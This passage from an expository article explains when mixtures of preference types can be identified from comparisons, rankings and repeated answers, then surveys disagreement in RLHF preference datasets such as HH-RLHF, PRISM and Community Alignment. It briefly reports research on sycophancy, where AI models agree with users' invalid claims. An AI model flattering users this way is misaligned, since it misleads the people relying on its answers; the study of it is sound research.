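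The fair-coin assumption is optimistic, because people with no preference may not choose at random. Suppose 30 percent of people prefer A, 30 percent prefer B and 40 percent have no preference. If those with no preference toss a coin, the result is 50-50. If they all pick the answer shown first, and that is A, the result is 70-30, and even the estimate of $\mu$ is wrong.

### Asking the same person twice

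Repeated questions reveal the persistent disagreement. Because each answer is +1 or −1, the product of two answers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. The chance that they differ is therefore half of one minus the average product. For answers from two different people, the average product is $\mu^2$. For two answers from the same person, it is the average of $m^2$ across people, which equals $\mu^2+\tau$. Subtracting one chance from the other gives

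$$D_{\text{different people}}-D_{\text{same person}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}-\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

So the persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is twice the gap between the rate at which people disagree with each other and the rate at which they disagree with themselves. If two people give different answers 50 percent of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 20 percent of the time, the gap is 0.3 and $\tau$ is 0.6. One of the controversial kidney pairs had roughly these figures. For an even split, the maximum value of $\tau$ is 1.

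In this example, about 250 people who each answer twice would usually be enough to estimate $\tau$ to within 0.1. Saravanan and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds for any population, but it requires much more data. An estimate within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence then takes about 3,500 pairs of repeated answers and 14,000 single ones.

A persistent disagreement of 0.6 doesn't determine $K$, the number of types. Two equally large types would produce it, with one choosing A 11 percent of the time and the other 89 percent. So would three types, if 30 percent of people always choose A, 30 percent always choose B and 40 percent toss a coin. A smooth distribution without types would produce it too, if many people are near each extreme and fewer are in between.

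The derivation assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from that person's stable tendency. People who remember their first answer break this assumption. Suppose nobody has any lasting preference, but on the second occasion 60 percent of people repeat their first answer and the rest choose at random again. They contradict themselves 20 percent of the time, so the formula gives 0.6 when the true value is 0. This is a reason to space out repeats and change the order of the options, as the kidney study did. If people's views really change between sessions, the formula gives too low a value, because real change is included in the estimate of chance.

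Even a correct estimate reflects every stable difference between people, not only differences in values. An annotator who reads "helpful" as "thorough" will keep disagreeing with one who reads it as "brief", even if both value helpfulness equally.

Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference and which way the others lean, but not whether they would lean the same way next time. Repeats and abstentions together determine $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$. Saravanan and colleagues illustrated this by simulating cases in which the anonymous data looked the same but the right response was either to average, to personalise or to ask again. A rule that used only the anonymous data did little better than chance, and only a rule that also used both repeats and abstentions reliably chose the right response.

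### The average score is hidden too

A developer who wants a single AI system for everyone might ignore types and look for the answer with the highest average score across people. Anonymous comparisons can't identify that answer either. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the ranking of options by average score can't be learned without information about the annotators. This is true even with only two options and two types, and for any model in which the probability of choosing an option changes continuously with the difference in scores.

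Suppose that, in a Bradley-Terry model, 80 percent of people choose A over B with probability 0.7, and the other 20 percent choose A with probability 0.01. The score differences are +0.85 for the majority and −4.60 for the minority, so B is ahead by 0.24 on average. Yet A wins 56.2 percent of comparisons, because a vote doesn't record how strongly the minority feels. If everyone instead chose A with probability 0.562, the data would be identical, but A would be ahead by 0.25 on average.

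Shirali and colleagues also proved that a large class of methods, including most of those used in practice, cannot use anonymous data to estimate how much score differences vary between people. Two linked answers from each annotator are enough for an approximate estimate. The answers can be to different questions, because a model trained on such pairs can learn to predict how often a person would answer one question the same way twice. This avoids the problem of annotators remembering their first answer, but the estimate then depends on how well the model generalises.

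The approximation treats the curve that turns scores into probabilities as a straight line, so it is most accurate when people don't differ much. For the two types that choose A 11 and 89 percent of the time, it gives a variance of 2.4 for their score differences, but the true variance is 4.3.

### Comparing several options

With only one pair of options, a 50-50 split has many possible explanations. Comparisons among several options contain more information, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts how the win rates for different pairs are related. If everyone has the same scores, and A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, then A must beat C 88 percent of the time.

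A mixture of two types breaks this pattern. Suppose half the population chooses A over B 95 percent of the time and B over C equally often, while for the other half both rates are 51 percent. The averages are still 73 percent, but A beats C only 76 percent of the time. The gap between 76 and 88 percent is evidence of more than one type, even though nobody recorded who gave which answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that this kind of evidence can be enough. If a population has two types that each follow a Bradley-Terry model, anonymous comparisons among at least five options determine both types' scores and their shares of the population in nearly all cases. The exceptions have zero volume among the possible combinations of scores and shares, as a line has zero area on a sheet of paper. Mathematicians call this generic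 identifiability.

Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns suggests why five options are needed. With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair's winning percentage gives one equation. Two types have $2(n-1)$ relative scores plus one share, which makes $2n-1$ unknowns. Four options give six percentages for seven unknowns, while five options give ten percentages for nine unknowns. But having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations and used software to check that one example had only one solution, apart from swapping the two types' labels. They then used algebraic geometry to extend this result to almost every other case.

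One natural exception is a population with two equally large types whose preferences are exactly opposite. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers this case. If one type chooses an option with probability 0.9, the other chooses it with probability 0.1, so every comparison splits 50-50, as it would if nobody had any preferences, however many options there are.

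Real camps are unlikely to be exactly balanced, but a population close to an exception is still hard to study. Suppose 55 percent of people rank A over B over C and 45 percent rank them in reverse, with neighbouring options one point apart on the Bradley-Terry scale. A then beats B 52.3 percent of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 53.8 percent of the time. If everyone were of a single type, the first two rates would imply 54.6 percent for the last pair. Detecting this difference with 80 percent probability would take about 90,000 comparisons of each pair, and would only show that one type doesn't fit.

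The result also requires each type to follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the model is slightly wrong, even a population with one type will give percentages that don't fit a single Bradley-Terry model, and the analysis will add a second type to fit them. Skewed scores produce extra components in analyses of survey data in the same way.

### Ranking longer lists

Rankings contain more information than anonymous comparisons because all the positions in a ranking come from the same person. The standard model for them is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, describe it as drawing balls from a bag. Each option is a ball with a positive weight $\theta$. The chance of drawing a ball is its weight divided by the total weight of the balls still in the bag, and the order of drawing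 is the ranking:

$$P(a_1\succ a_2\succ\dots\succ a_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{m-1}\frac{\theta_{a_i}}{\theta_{a_i}+\theta_{a_{i+1}}+\dots+\theta_{a_m}}$$

In a Plackett-Luce model, if someone gives care a weight of 0.5, loyalty 0.3 and freedom 0.2, the chance that they rank the three in that order is 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 30 percent. In a mixture of $K$ such models, each type has its own weights.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a mixture of $K$ types ranking $m$ options is not identifiable if $m$ is at most $2K-1$. In other words, there are at least two different mixtures that produce exactly the same rankings. For two types, this happens with three options. Applying their construction to rankings of care, loyalty and freedom gives the following pair of populations:

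| Population | Share of people | Weight on care | Weight on loyalty | Weight on freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In both populations, 52 percent of rankings put care first, 29.3 percent put it second and 18.7 percent put it last. Loyalty and freedom are interchangeable, so each complete ranking is also as common in one population as in the other. But in the first population both types give care the most weight, while a fifth of the second population gives it the least. A researcher couldn't determine whether that minority exists, even with unlimited rankings of these three values.

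The general proof also uses types that differ only in the weight of one option. Only that option's position in a ranking then helps distinguish the types, so each type can be represented by a list of $m$ probabilities, one for each position. If there are $2K$ lists and at most $2K-1$ positions, the lists can't be linearly independent. Zhao and colleagues showed how to choose them so that a weighted average of $K$ lists equals a weighted average of the other $K$.

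This theorem says that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. Zhao and colleagues also proved that, with at least six options, mixtures are identifiable in nearly all cases if

$$K\le\left\lfloor\frac{m-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. This allows two types with six options, six types with eight, and 24 types with ten. Five types ranking eight options fall under both theorems, so there are mixtures that the rankings can't distinguish, but a randomly chosen mixture would almost certainly not be one of them.

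Gormley and Murphy's analysis of Irish voters has neither guarantee. They fitted four types to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Five candidates are fewer than the eight needed to avoid the first theorem and the six required for the second. Zhao and colleagues did not find a different set of blocs that fits equally well, but they point out that one may exist.

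With a long list of options, different mixtures can still be indistinguishable if each person ranks only a few options. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that this can happen even when $m$ is at least $2K$.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four options. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. If each person ranks only two or three of the options, the two populations produce identical results. For instance, half of each population ranks A, B and C in the order A, B, C, and the other half in the order B, A, C.

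The two populations differ in how people's choices are correlated. People who put A before B also put C before D in the first population, but D before C in the second. A ranking of all four options reveals this difference. Two ordinary comparisons, A with B and C with D, would also reveal it if researchers knew that the same person had made both.

### Why three options can reveal what two can't

Longer rankings take effort. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, in theory, asking each anonymous person to pick the best of three options can be enough to determine how preferences vary across the whole population, but asking them to choose between two is not.

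They adapt a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. The theorem assumes, as many choice experiments do, that scores are weighted sums of known features, such as relevance and style, and that people differ only in their weights $\beta$. The chance of choosing an option is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' scores. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

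To see why the number of options matters, suppose there is one feature, which one option has in amount $x$ and the others don't have at all. Writing $E$ for the average across people, and expanding the choice probabilities for small $x$, gives

$$\text{two options: }\ \frac12+\frac{E[\beta]x}{4}-\frac{E[\beta^3]x^3}{48}+\dots$$

$$\text{three options: }\ \frac13+\frac{2E[\beta]x}{9}+\frac{E[\beta^2]x^2}{27}+\dots$$

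With two options, only odd powers of $\beta$ appear, so the data contain no information about $E[\beta^2]$, which is needed to work out how much people vary. With three options, $E[\beta^2]$ appears in the second term after the constant.

Suppose the feature is humour. Half the population likes it and chooses a funny answer over a plain one 88 percent of the time, and the other half does so 12 percent of the time. The population as a whole then chooses the funny answer 50 percent of the time, just as it would if nobody cared about humour. When there is one funny answer and two plain ones, 42.5 percent of people choose the funny one, compared with 33.3 percent if nobody cared.

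The problem with two options also arises in populations that aren't evenly split, because they can still contain equal numbers of people with opposite weights. For example, suppose 10 percent of people like humour and 10 percent dislike it equally strongly. Replacing both groups with people who don't care about humour would leave the overall result of every two-way comparison unchanged. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result because they assume exactly two types, while Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of weights.

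The theorem for three options has several conditions besides the form of the scores and the choice formula:

- Each person must choose among at least three options, and there must be unlimited people.
- The options' features must vary continuously, in every combination, around a point where they are all zero.
- People's weights must be unrelated to the features of the options they see. A site that shows jokes mainly to people who like them would violate this.
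- The averages of the powers of $\beta$ must be finite and must not grow too quickly (the Carleman condition). This holds for most common distributions, including the bell curve.

The second condition is hard to meet with written answers, because researchers can't easily make an answer slightly funnier without also changing how relevant or clear it is. They must also know the features in advance, or they could attribute disagreement about an unmeasured feature to something else.

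The choice formula may be the weakest assumption. It implies that adding a second plain answer takes votes from the first plain answer and the funny one in proportion to their existing shares. If the two plain answers are nearly identical, people may treat them as a single option. The funny answer could then win 50 percent of three-way choices in a population where nobody cares about humour, and the fitted model would wrongly indicate a disagreement about humour.

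Chidambaram and colleagues also consider two-way comparisons by a single person, which can identify the person's weights if the comparisons vary enough to separate all the features. But a model with 1,000 features needs at least 1,000 different comparisons per person, and the formula requires the probability behind each choice, which a single answer doesn't reveal. They acknowledge that richer models would require more answers, and that extending their results beyond weighted sums of features is an open problem.

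The theorem for three options shows that, if its conditions hold, the whole distribution of weights can be recovered, including any gap between types. It is therefore more relevant to whether types exist than results that assume $K$ types from the start. But it assumes unlimited data, and a distribution's finer details take far more data to recover than its average or spread.

### How many answers each person must give

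A simpler setting shows how quickly the requirements grow. Suppose each person answers $t$ equivalent yes-or-no questions, meaning that the same probability $p$ of saying yes applies to all of them. The share of people who say yes exactly $j$ times is

$$P(j\text{ of }t)=\binom{t}{j}\,E\!\left[p^{\,j}(1-p)^{t-j}\right]$$

If we multiply out the bracket, the highest power of $p$ is $p^t$, so the results depend only on the population's averages of $p, p^2,\dots,p^t$, which statisticians call its first $t$ moments. Two populations with the same first $t$ moments give the same results, however many people take part. Saravanan and colleagues analyze the first two cases. One answer per person reveals only the average of $p$, and two reveal the average of $p^2$ as well.

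This explains why, in the earlier example of helping a stranger or a friend, three choices per person could not distinguish probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 from two equally large types at 0.211 and 0.789. In both populations, the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and $p^3$ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The averages of $p^4$ differ, so a fourth answer separates the two:

| Times a person says yes, out of four | Spread evenly | Two types |
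|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 19.4% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 19.4% |

Researchers who compare only the share of people who say yes every time, 20.0 against 19.4 percent, need a sample of about 40,000 for an 80 percent chance of rejecting the smooth population at the 5 percent significance level. A test that uses all five rows needs about 1,100 people, because the largest difference is in the middle row.

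Two types are the easiest case. More types can imitate the smooth population more closely, so both the number of answers and the number of people have to rise. The next table gives the requirements for telling the evenly spread population from the set of types that imitates it best, with the same significance level and the same 80 percent chance:

| Number of types | Answers needed from each person | People needed |
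|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | About 1,100 |
| 3 | 6 | About 16,500 |
| 4 | 8 | About 250,000 |

Each extra type requires two more answers per person and roughly 15 times as many people. The European Social Survey could meet the requirement for three types if it included six equivalent questions, but the samples of a few hundred people in most moral foundations studies are too small even for two types.

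However, if a population consists of $K$ types, each with its own fixed probability, then $2K$ equivalent answers per person rule out every other distribution. Given enough people, four answers each would therefore establish that the two types at 0.211 and 0.789 exist. A finite sample could not rule out two narrow humps around those values, but humps with almost nobody between them would still be types in the sense of groups separated by a gap.

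All of this assumes that the questions are equivalent and that each person's answers are independent. Repeating one question ensures equivalence, but people may remember their earlier answers, which would make the answers dependent. Using different questions avoids the memory problem, but they aren't equivalent if one is more appealing and therefore more likely to get a yes.

### Linking answers and adding other information

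Asking each person different questions can help identify types if researchers know which answers came from the same person. Suppose there are two types and each person answers two yes-or-no questions. The four possible answer patterns give three independent percentages, but there are five unknowns, which are each type's probability of answering yes to each question and the share of people who belong to the first type. With three questions there are seven independent percentages and seven unknowns, and in nearly all cases the data determine the types if answers are independent within each type. The analyst has still assumed that there are two types, and testing that assumption requires more questions.

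A random code for each annotator is enough to link their answers without revealing their name. In the four-option example from *MoPLEx*, such codes would let two-way comparisons provide the same information as a full ranking.

Even if researchers know which options each type would never choose, as vegans never choose meat, one anonymous choice from each person may not reveal how common each type is. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Identifying Behavioral Types*. If each type can be paired with a different option that it might choose, the data determine the types' shares for almost any given set of choice probabilities. But researchers don't know those probabilities, and different probabilities can imply different shares. If 45 percent of diners order meat, non-vegans could be 75 percent of diners and order it 60 percent of the time, or 50 percent of diners and order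 it 90 percent of the time. Kops and colleagues show that several choices from each person can identify both the shares and the probabilities, under further conditions.

Shared features are another way to connect answers to different questions. If 100 possible answers each have their own score, each type has 99 relative scores to estimate. If five features determine the scores, each type has only five weights to estimate, and every comparison helps to estimate them. This works only if the features include what people disagree about.

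Comparisons also leave the scale of disagreement undetermined in some models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that give each answer an average score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, with scores following a bell curve. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged. Their solution is to add two absolute judgments of each answer, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is at least good. If these judgments correspond to fixed thresholds $c_1$ and $c_2$, then

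$$s=\frac{c_2-c_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=c_1+s\,z_1$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the shares of people who say yes to each judgment, converted to positions on a standard bell curve. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84 percent call an answer acceptable and 50 percent call it good, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 1. If only 69 percent call another answer acceptable but 50 percent still call it good, its average is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2.

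Absolute judgments reveal how much the scores vary but not whether people form types, because the model assumes a bell curve. They also bring back differences in response style, since one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable". In their experiments on preference datasets, Fang and colleagues took the absolute judgments from other reward models and AI judges, so the resulting scale does not come from the annotators alone.

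Adding answers to a ranking reveals nothing new about annotators unless they rank those answers. To lengthen short rankings, Li and colleagues have a language model write extra answers, and their MoPLEx algorithm assumes that people would have ranked these below the originals, without asking anyone to rank them. They prove that mixtures are identifiable from the longer lists, but the proof is for rankings in which the extra answers could have come first, which the assumption rules out. The assumption may help the algorithm settle on one solution, but it can't show that the solution is right, because two populations with identical rankings before the extra answers are added will also have identical rankings afterwards.

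## Ratings of AI answers: what disagreement in preference datasets consists of

Public datasets of people's choices between AI answers contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Developers collect them to train reward models, and some researchers also hope to learn about people's values from them. But most of the disagreement that researchers have traced in these datasets concerns an answer's length, layout or purpose, and in many datasets the answers being compared rarely express different values.

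### Four datasets and what they record

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Comparisons | Median per person | Can researchers link one person's choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 crowdworkers | 169,352 | – | No |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | About 100,000 and 140,000 in two large releases | – | Not well enough to study individuals |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 27,172 | 19 | Yes, and to a personal profile |
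| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | 233,319 | 67 | Yes, and to demographic details |

The AI company Anthropic built HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") by asking crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 28 of the 115 workers made most of the comparisons, which implies an average of at least 3,000 each. That would be enough to describe those 28 people's preferences in detail, but the published data don't show who made which comparison. As a result, researchers cannot tell whether disagreement about any one pair of answers is persistent or due to chance.

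Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, collects votes from people who visit the site to try AI models. They write their own requests and usually compare answers from two different models. The voters select themselves, so they don't represent any particular population.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records much more about each person. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they think AI should behave. Each then held up to six conversations with AI models. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". A code links each person's ratings to their survey answers. The sample includes groups matched to the British and American censuses, but overall it leans towards white, Western and educated people. Participants wrote their own messages,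 so two people almost never judged the same answers.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see both how people differ on one question and what one person prefers across many. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Unlike the kidney study, none of the four datasets was designed to have the same person answer the same question twice, so researchers cannot use them to measure directly how often people would reverse a choice.

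### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the causes of disagreement in two other datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. In 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured different answers and at least one saw more than a slight difference. At least two annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

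The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the AI says it is unable to help | 4% | 4% |
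| One answer refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed on whether to prefer a 53-word answer or a 356-word one. In another, a user told the AI to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other imitated its command line.

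Of these causes, refusals on safety grounds are the most clearly connected to values. People who disagree about whether an AI should suggest ways to physically discipline a pet may well disagree about how to treat animals. Such cases did not appear in the HelpSteer2 sample, which suggests that the amount of moral disagreement in a dataset depends heavily on what users ask. The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the three researchers who labelled them agreed only moderately about the causes.

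Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The examples support this, since both choices are usually reasonable. But a reasonable choice may not reflect a lasting preference. Someone who picks the short answer in the necklace example today might prefer the long one on a less busy day. The study therefore identifies what people disagree about, but not how much of the disagreement persists.

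### Finding patterns in the choices

Reading pairs of answers by hand to find how they differ is slow, and researchers may find only what they expect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *What's In My Human Feedback?* Their method converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which the feature is strong. Finally, the method estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people choose an answer, holding length constant.

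Across seven datasets, these features captured about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) had a similar goal in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, where they used a language model to propose principles that would explain people's choices. Movva and colleagues tested both methods on five datasets and found that 43 of their 50 features were significant predictors, compared with 28 of 50 principles from the earlier method. Those principles tended to be more general.

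Direct answers and structured formatting did well across datasets, but most other preferences depended on the setting. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Voters in Chatbot Arena liked flippant jokes, but HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did not. A mixture model fitted to the two datasets combined could easily produce a permissive component and a cautious one, but these might only reflect the difference between a public website and a paid task with instructions.

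Only Community Alignment had enough choices per person for Movva and colleagues to study individuals. For each feature they estimated an average effect and how much that effect varies between annotators, both on the Bradley-Terry scale. These five features divided people most:

| What the answer does | Average effect | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
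| Uses prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Gives practical suggestions, not ethical or social critique | +0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasises environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |

Layout was by far the most divisive feature, though the last three features have some connection to values. Assuming that effects follow a bell curve across annotators, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of people prefer prose to lists. The same calculation suggests that about 10 percent favour answers that emphasise sustainability and about 11 percent favour cultural or spiritual reflections. Because these minorities are the tails of an assumed bell curve, they are not evidence that people fall into distinct types.

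A liking for lists can be as stable as a value and influence as many choices, but people who like lists don't usually think lists are right or important. A mixture model has no information about this distinction, so if it were fitted to Community Alignment, it might well separate people who like lists from people who like prose before it separated any groups with different values.

### How much of the material concerns values

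Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users when they shouldn't. To find out whether human choices encourage it, they sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets. They kept those in which the user made at least one claim and had an AI model label what the claims were about. An example could have several labels:

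| Content of the user's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 92% | 86% | 59% |
| Morality or relationships | 13% | 18% | 30% |
| The user's own actions or work | 48% | 64% | 69% |
| The user's view of themselves | 13% | 10% | 37% |
| The nature of AI | 6% | 9% | 3% |

Only a minority of the examples contained a claim, and these are percentages of that minority. If the researchers drew the full 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, just under 5 percent of each sample contained a claim about morality or relationships. This probably underestimates how often values come up, since someone can ask for advice on a moral problem without claiming anything.

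A conversation about values can also lead to a choice that has nothing to do with them. Participants in PRISM had to hold two of their six conversations about something that represented their values and two about something controversial. Yet *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the dataset with a question about who is president of South Africa. One model named Jacob Zuma and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, the current president, and the participant preferred the correct answer. Apart from perhaps a preference for accuracy, that choice shows nothing about the participant's priorities.

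Even when the content is moral, people's choices differ between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at moral or interpersonal claims that their AI judge classified as invalid. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user by a margin of 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the margin was −2 points. The researchers note that Chatbot Arena collects votes from users in an open contest between models, while Community Alignment asks annotators from several countries to consider their values. The gap may therefore come from the task as much as from the people.

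### When every answer expresses the same values

A choice can reveal a difference in values only if the answers differ in the values they express. In the Bradley-Terry model with known features, a feature present equally in both answers does not affect the choice, however much the person cares about it.

Suppose two users tell an AI that they are struggling with a loss. One would prefer an answer that draws on religious faith, and the other a secular answer. If both candidate answers are secular, the two users may both pick the warmer one, and the data will show agreement. Adding more annotators won't reveal the difference, because none of them can choose a religious answer if none is offered.

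Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that this problem is common. They gave everyday requests to 21 language models, and an AI judge classified the answers on the two dimensions of Inglehart and Welzel's map: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. Of the sets of four answers from the same model, only 15 percent contained a traditional answer and 30 percent contained one that leaned towards survival values.

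Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, which is an inefficient way to find rare ones. If each answer has a 4 percent chance of expressing traditional values, a set of four contains a traditional answer 15 percent of the time. Raising that to 60 percent would take 23 independent answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead told one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". With this method, which they call negatively correlated sampling, 60 percent of sets contained a traditional answer and 53 percent contained a survival-oriented one, although the instruction mentioned neither.

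They then tested whether a model could learn values from each kind of set. Starting with the requests from PRISM, they had an AI judge play an annotator who always picks the answer closest to one value. They trained language models on these choices and measured how often the new answers expressed that value more than the original model's answers did. For a large Llama model trained with a standard method, the results were:

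| Source of the candidate answers | Traditional values | Survival values |
|---|---|---|
| One model, independent answers | 50% | 58% |
| 21 models, PRISM's original answers | 53% | 60% |
| One model, deliberately diverse answers | 82% | 85% |

A result of 50 percent means no change. Answers from 21 models were barely more useful than answers from one, because the models tended to express the same values. Deliberately diverse answers improved all but one of the results, and in that case the researchers showed a smaller model some examples without retraining it. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment shows that similar answers can hide a difference in values, but not how large such differences are among real people.

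Community Alignment, which uses the new method, showed annotators three deliberately diverse answers and one ordinary one for the first message in each conversation, and four diverse ones for later messages. Movva and colleagues found that this changed what the dataset can measure. Answers in PRISM to questions about abortion or religion differed mainly in whether the model engaged with the topic, while answers in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options, or whether they discussed social justice.

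Instructing a model to represent diverse values can lead it to add values where users don't want them, and annotators may then reject the answer for being off topic. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, even though 75 percent of annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability usually had little to do with the request.

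### Stated values, country and politics

If people's choices between AI answers reflect their values, their stated values should predict those choices. Kirk and colleagues asked participants in PRISM how important various qualities are in an AI, and later had them rate their reasons for choosing particular answers. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. A lack of variation may also contribute, since nearly everyone rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. People disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values. The average was 54 with a standard deviation of 26, and the answers were close to a bell curve, with no sign of two separate groups.

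Country was a poor predictor of which answers people preferred in a survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. They recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries and showed each person 20 of 60 everyday requests. Every request came with four answers: one from each end of a value dimension, a balanced one and an ordinary one from a Llama model. Each person's score was the average of their choices, excluding choices of the ordinary answer. In all five countries the scores formed a single hump around the balanced position, with many people on each side. The distributions were so similar that the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions did not explain differences between countries, perhaps because requests for travel tips or wedding toasts are not political.

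The choices the researchers left out did differ by country. Americans picked the ordinary answer 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. The ordinary answers mostly leaned towards self-expression, so the gap could partly reflect values, but it could also reflect translation or what people are used to.

The spread of scores within each country is also hard to interpret, because each score depends on very few choices. About 14 of a person's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, and a typical American had only about three choices left on each dimension after the ordinary answers were removed. If everyone picked at random among the other three answers, 37 percent of people would score above the midpoint on a given dimension and 37 percent below it, so the survey may exaggerate how much people persistently differ. It also can't rule out distinct types of people, because this much noise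 could hide a gap between two groups.

Politics has a clearer connection to choices in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues found that the effects of sustainability and of cultural or spiritual reflections on which answers annotators chose varied significantly with their political views. Country was related to whether people liked answers that promote traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority. Age, education and gender were related to the preference for lists over prose. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but even a small difference can be statistically significant in such a large dataset, and the tests don't measure how well politics or country would predict an individual's choices.

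### Are preferences evidence of values?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences don't adequately represent human values. A ranking of options omits the reasons behind it and the meaning of concepts such as kindness or dignity. Giving each option a single score also assumes that people can always weigh one value against another, but some values may have no common measure. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

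In preference datasets, annotators who choose the same answer may have different values. For example, an atheist may choose a secular answer about loss because it fits their beliefs, while a religious person may choose it because spiritual comfort from a machine feels hollow. Annotators who have to pick one answer also cannot report that the answers are too different to compare.

People may also judge an answer by what they expect of an assistant. In PRISM, answers that asserted definite opinions on controversial topics did worse, as did answers that declined to give any opinion. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion may both want an AI to discuss the subject informatively without taking sides. They would then choose the same answers even though their values about abortion conflict.

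The main reply is that choices can be evidence of values even though the two aren't the same thing. Tom's choice on one Saturday revealed little about his values, but many similar choices would reveal more. The sustainability result can support both the objection and this reply. Annotators' average dislike of such answers probably had more to do with relevance than with the environment, but relevance alone doesn't easily explain why the strength of the dislike varied with their politics.

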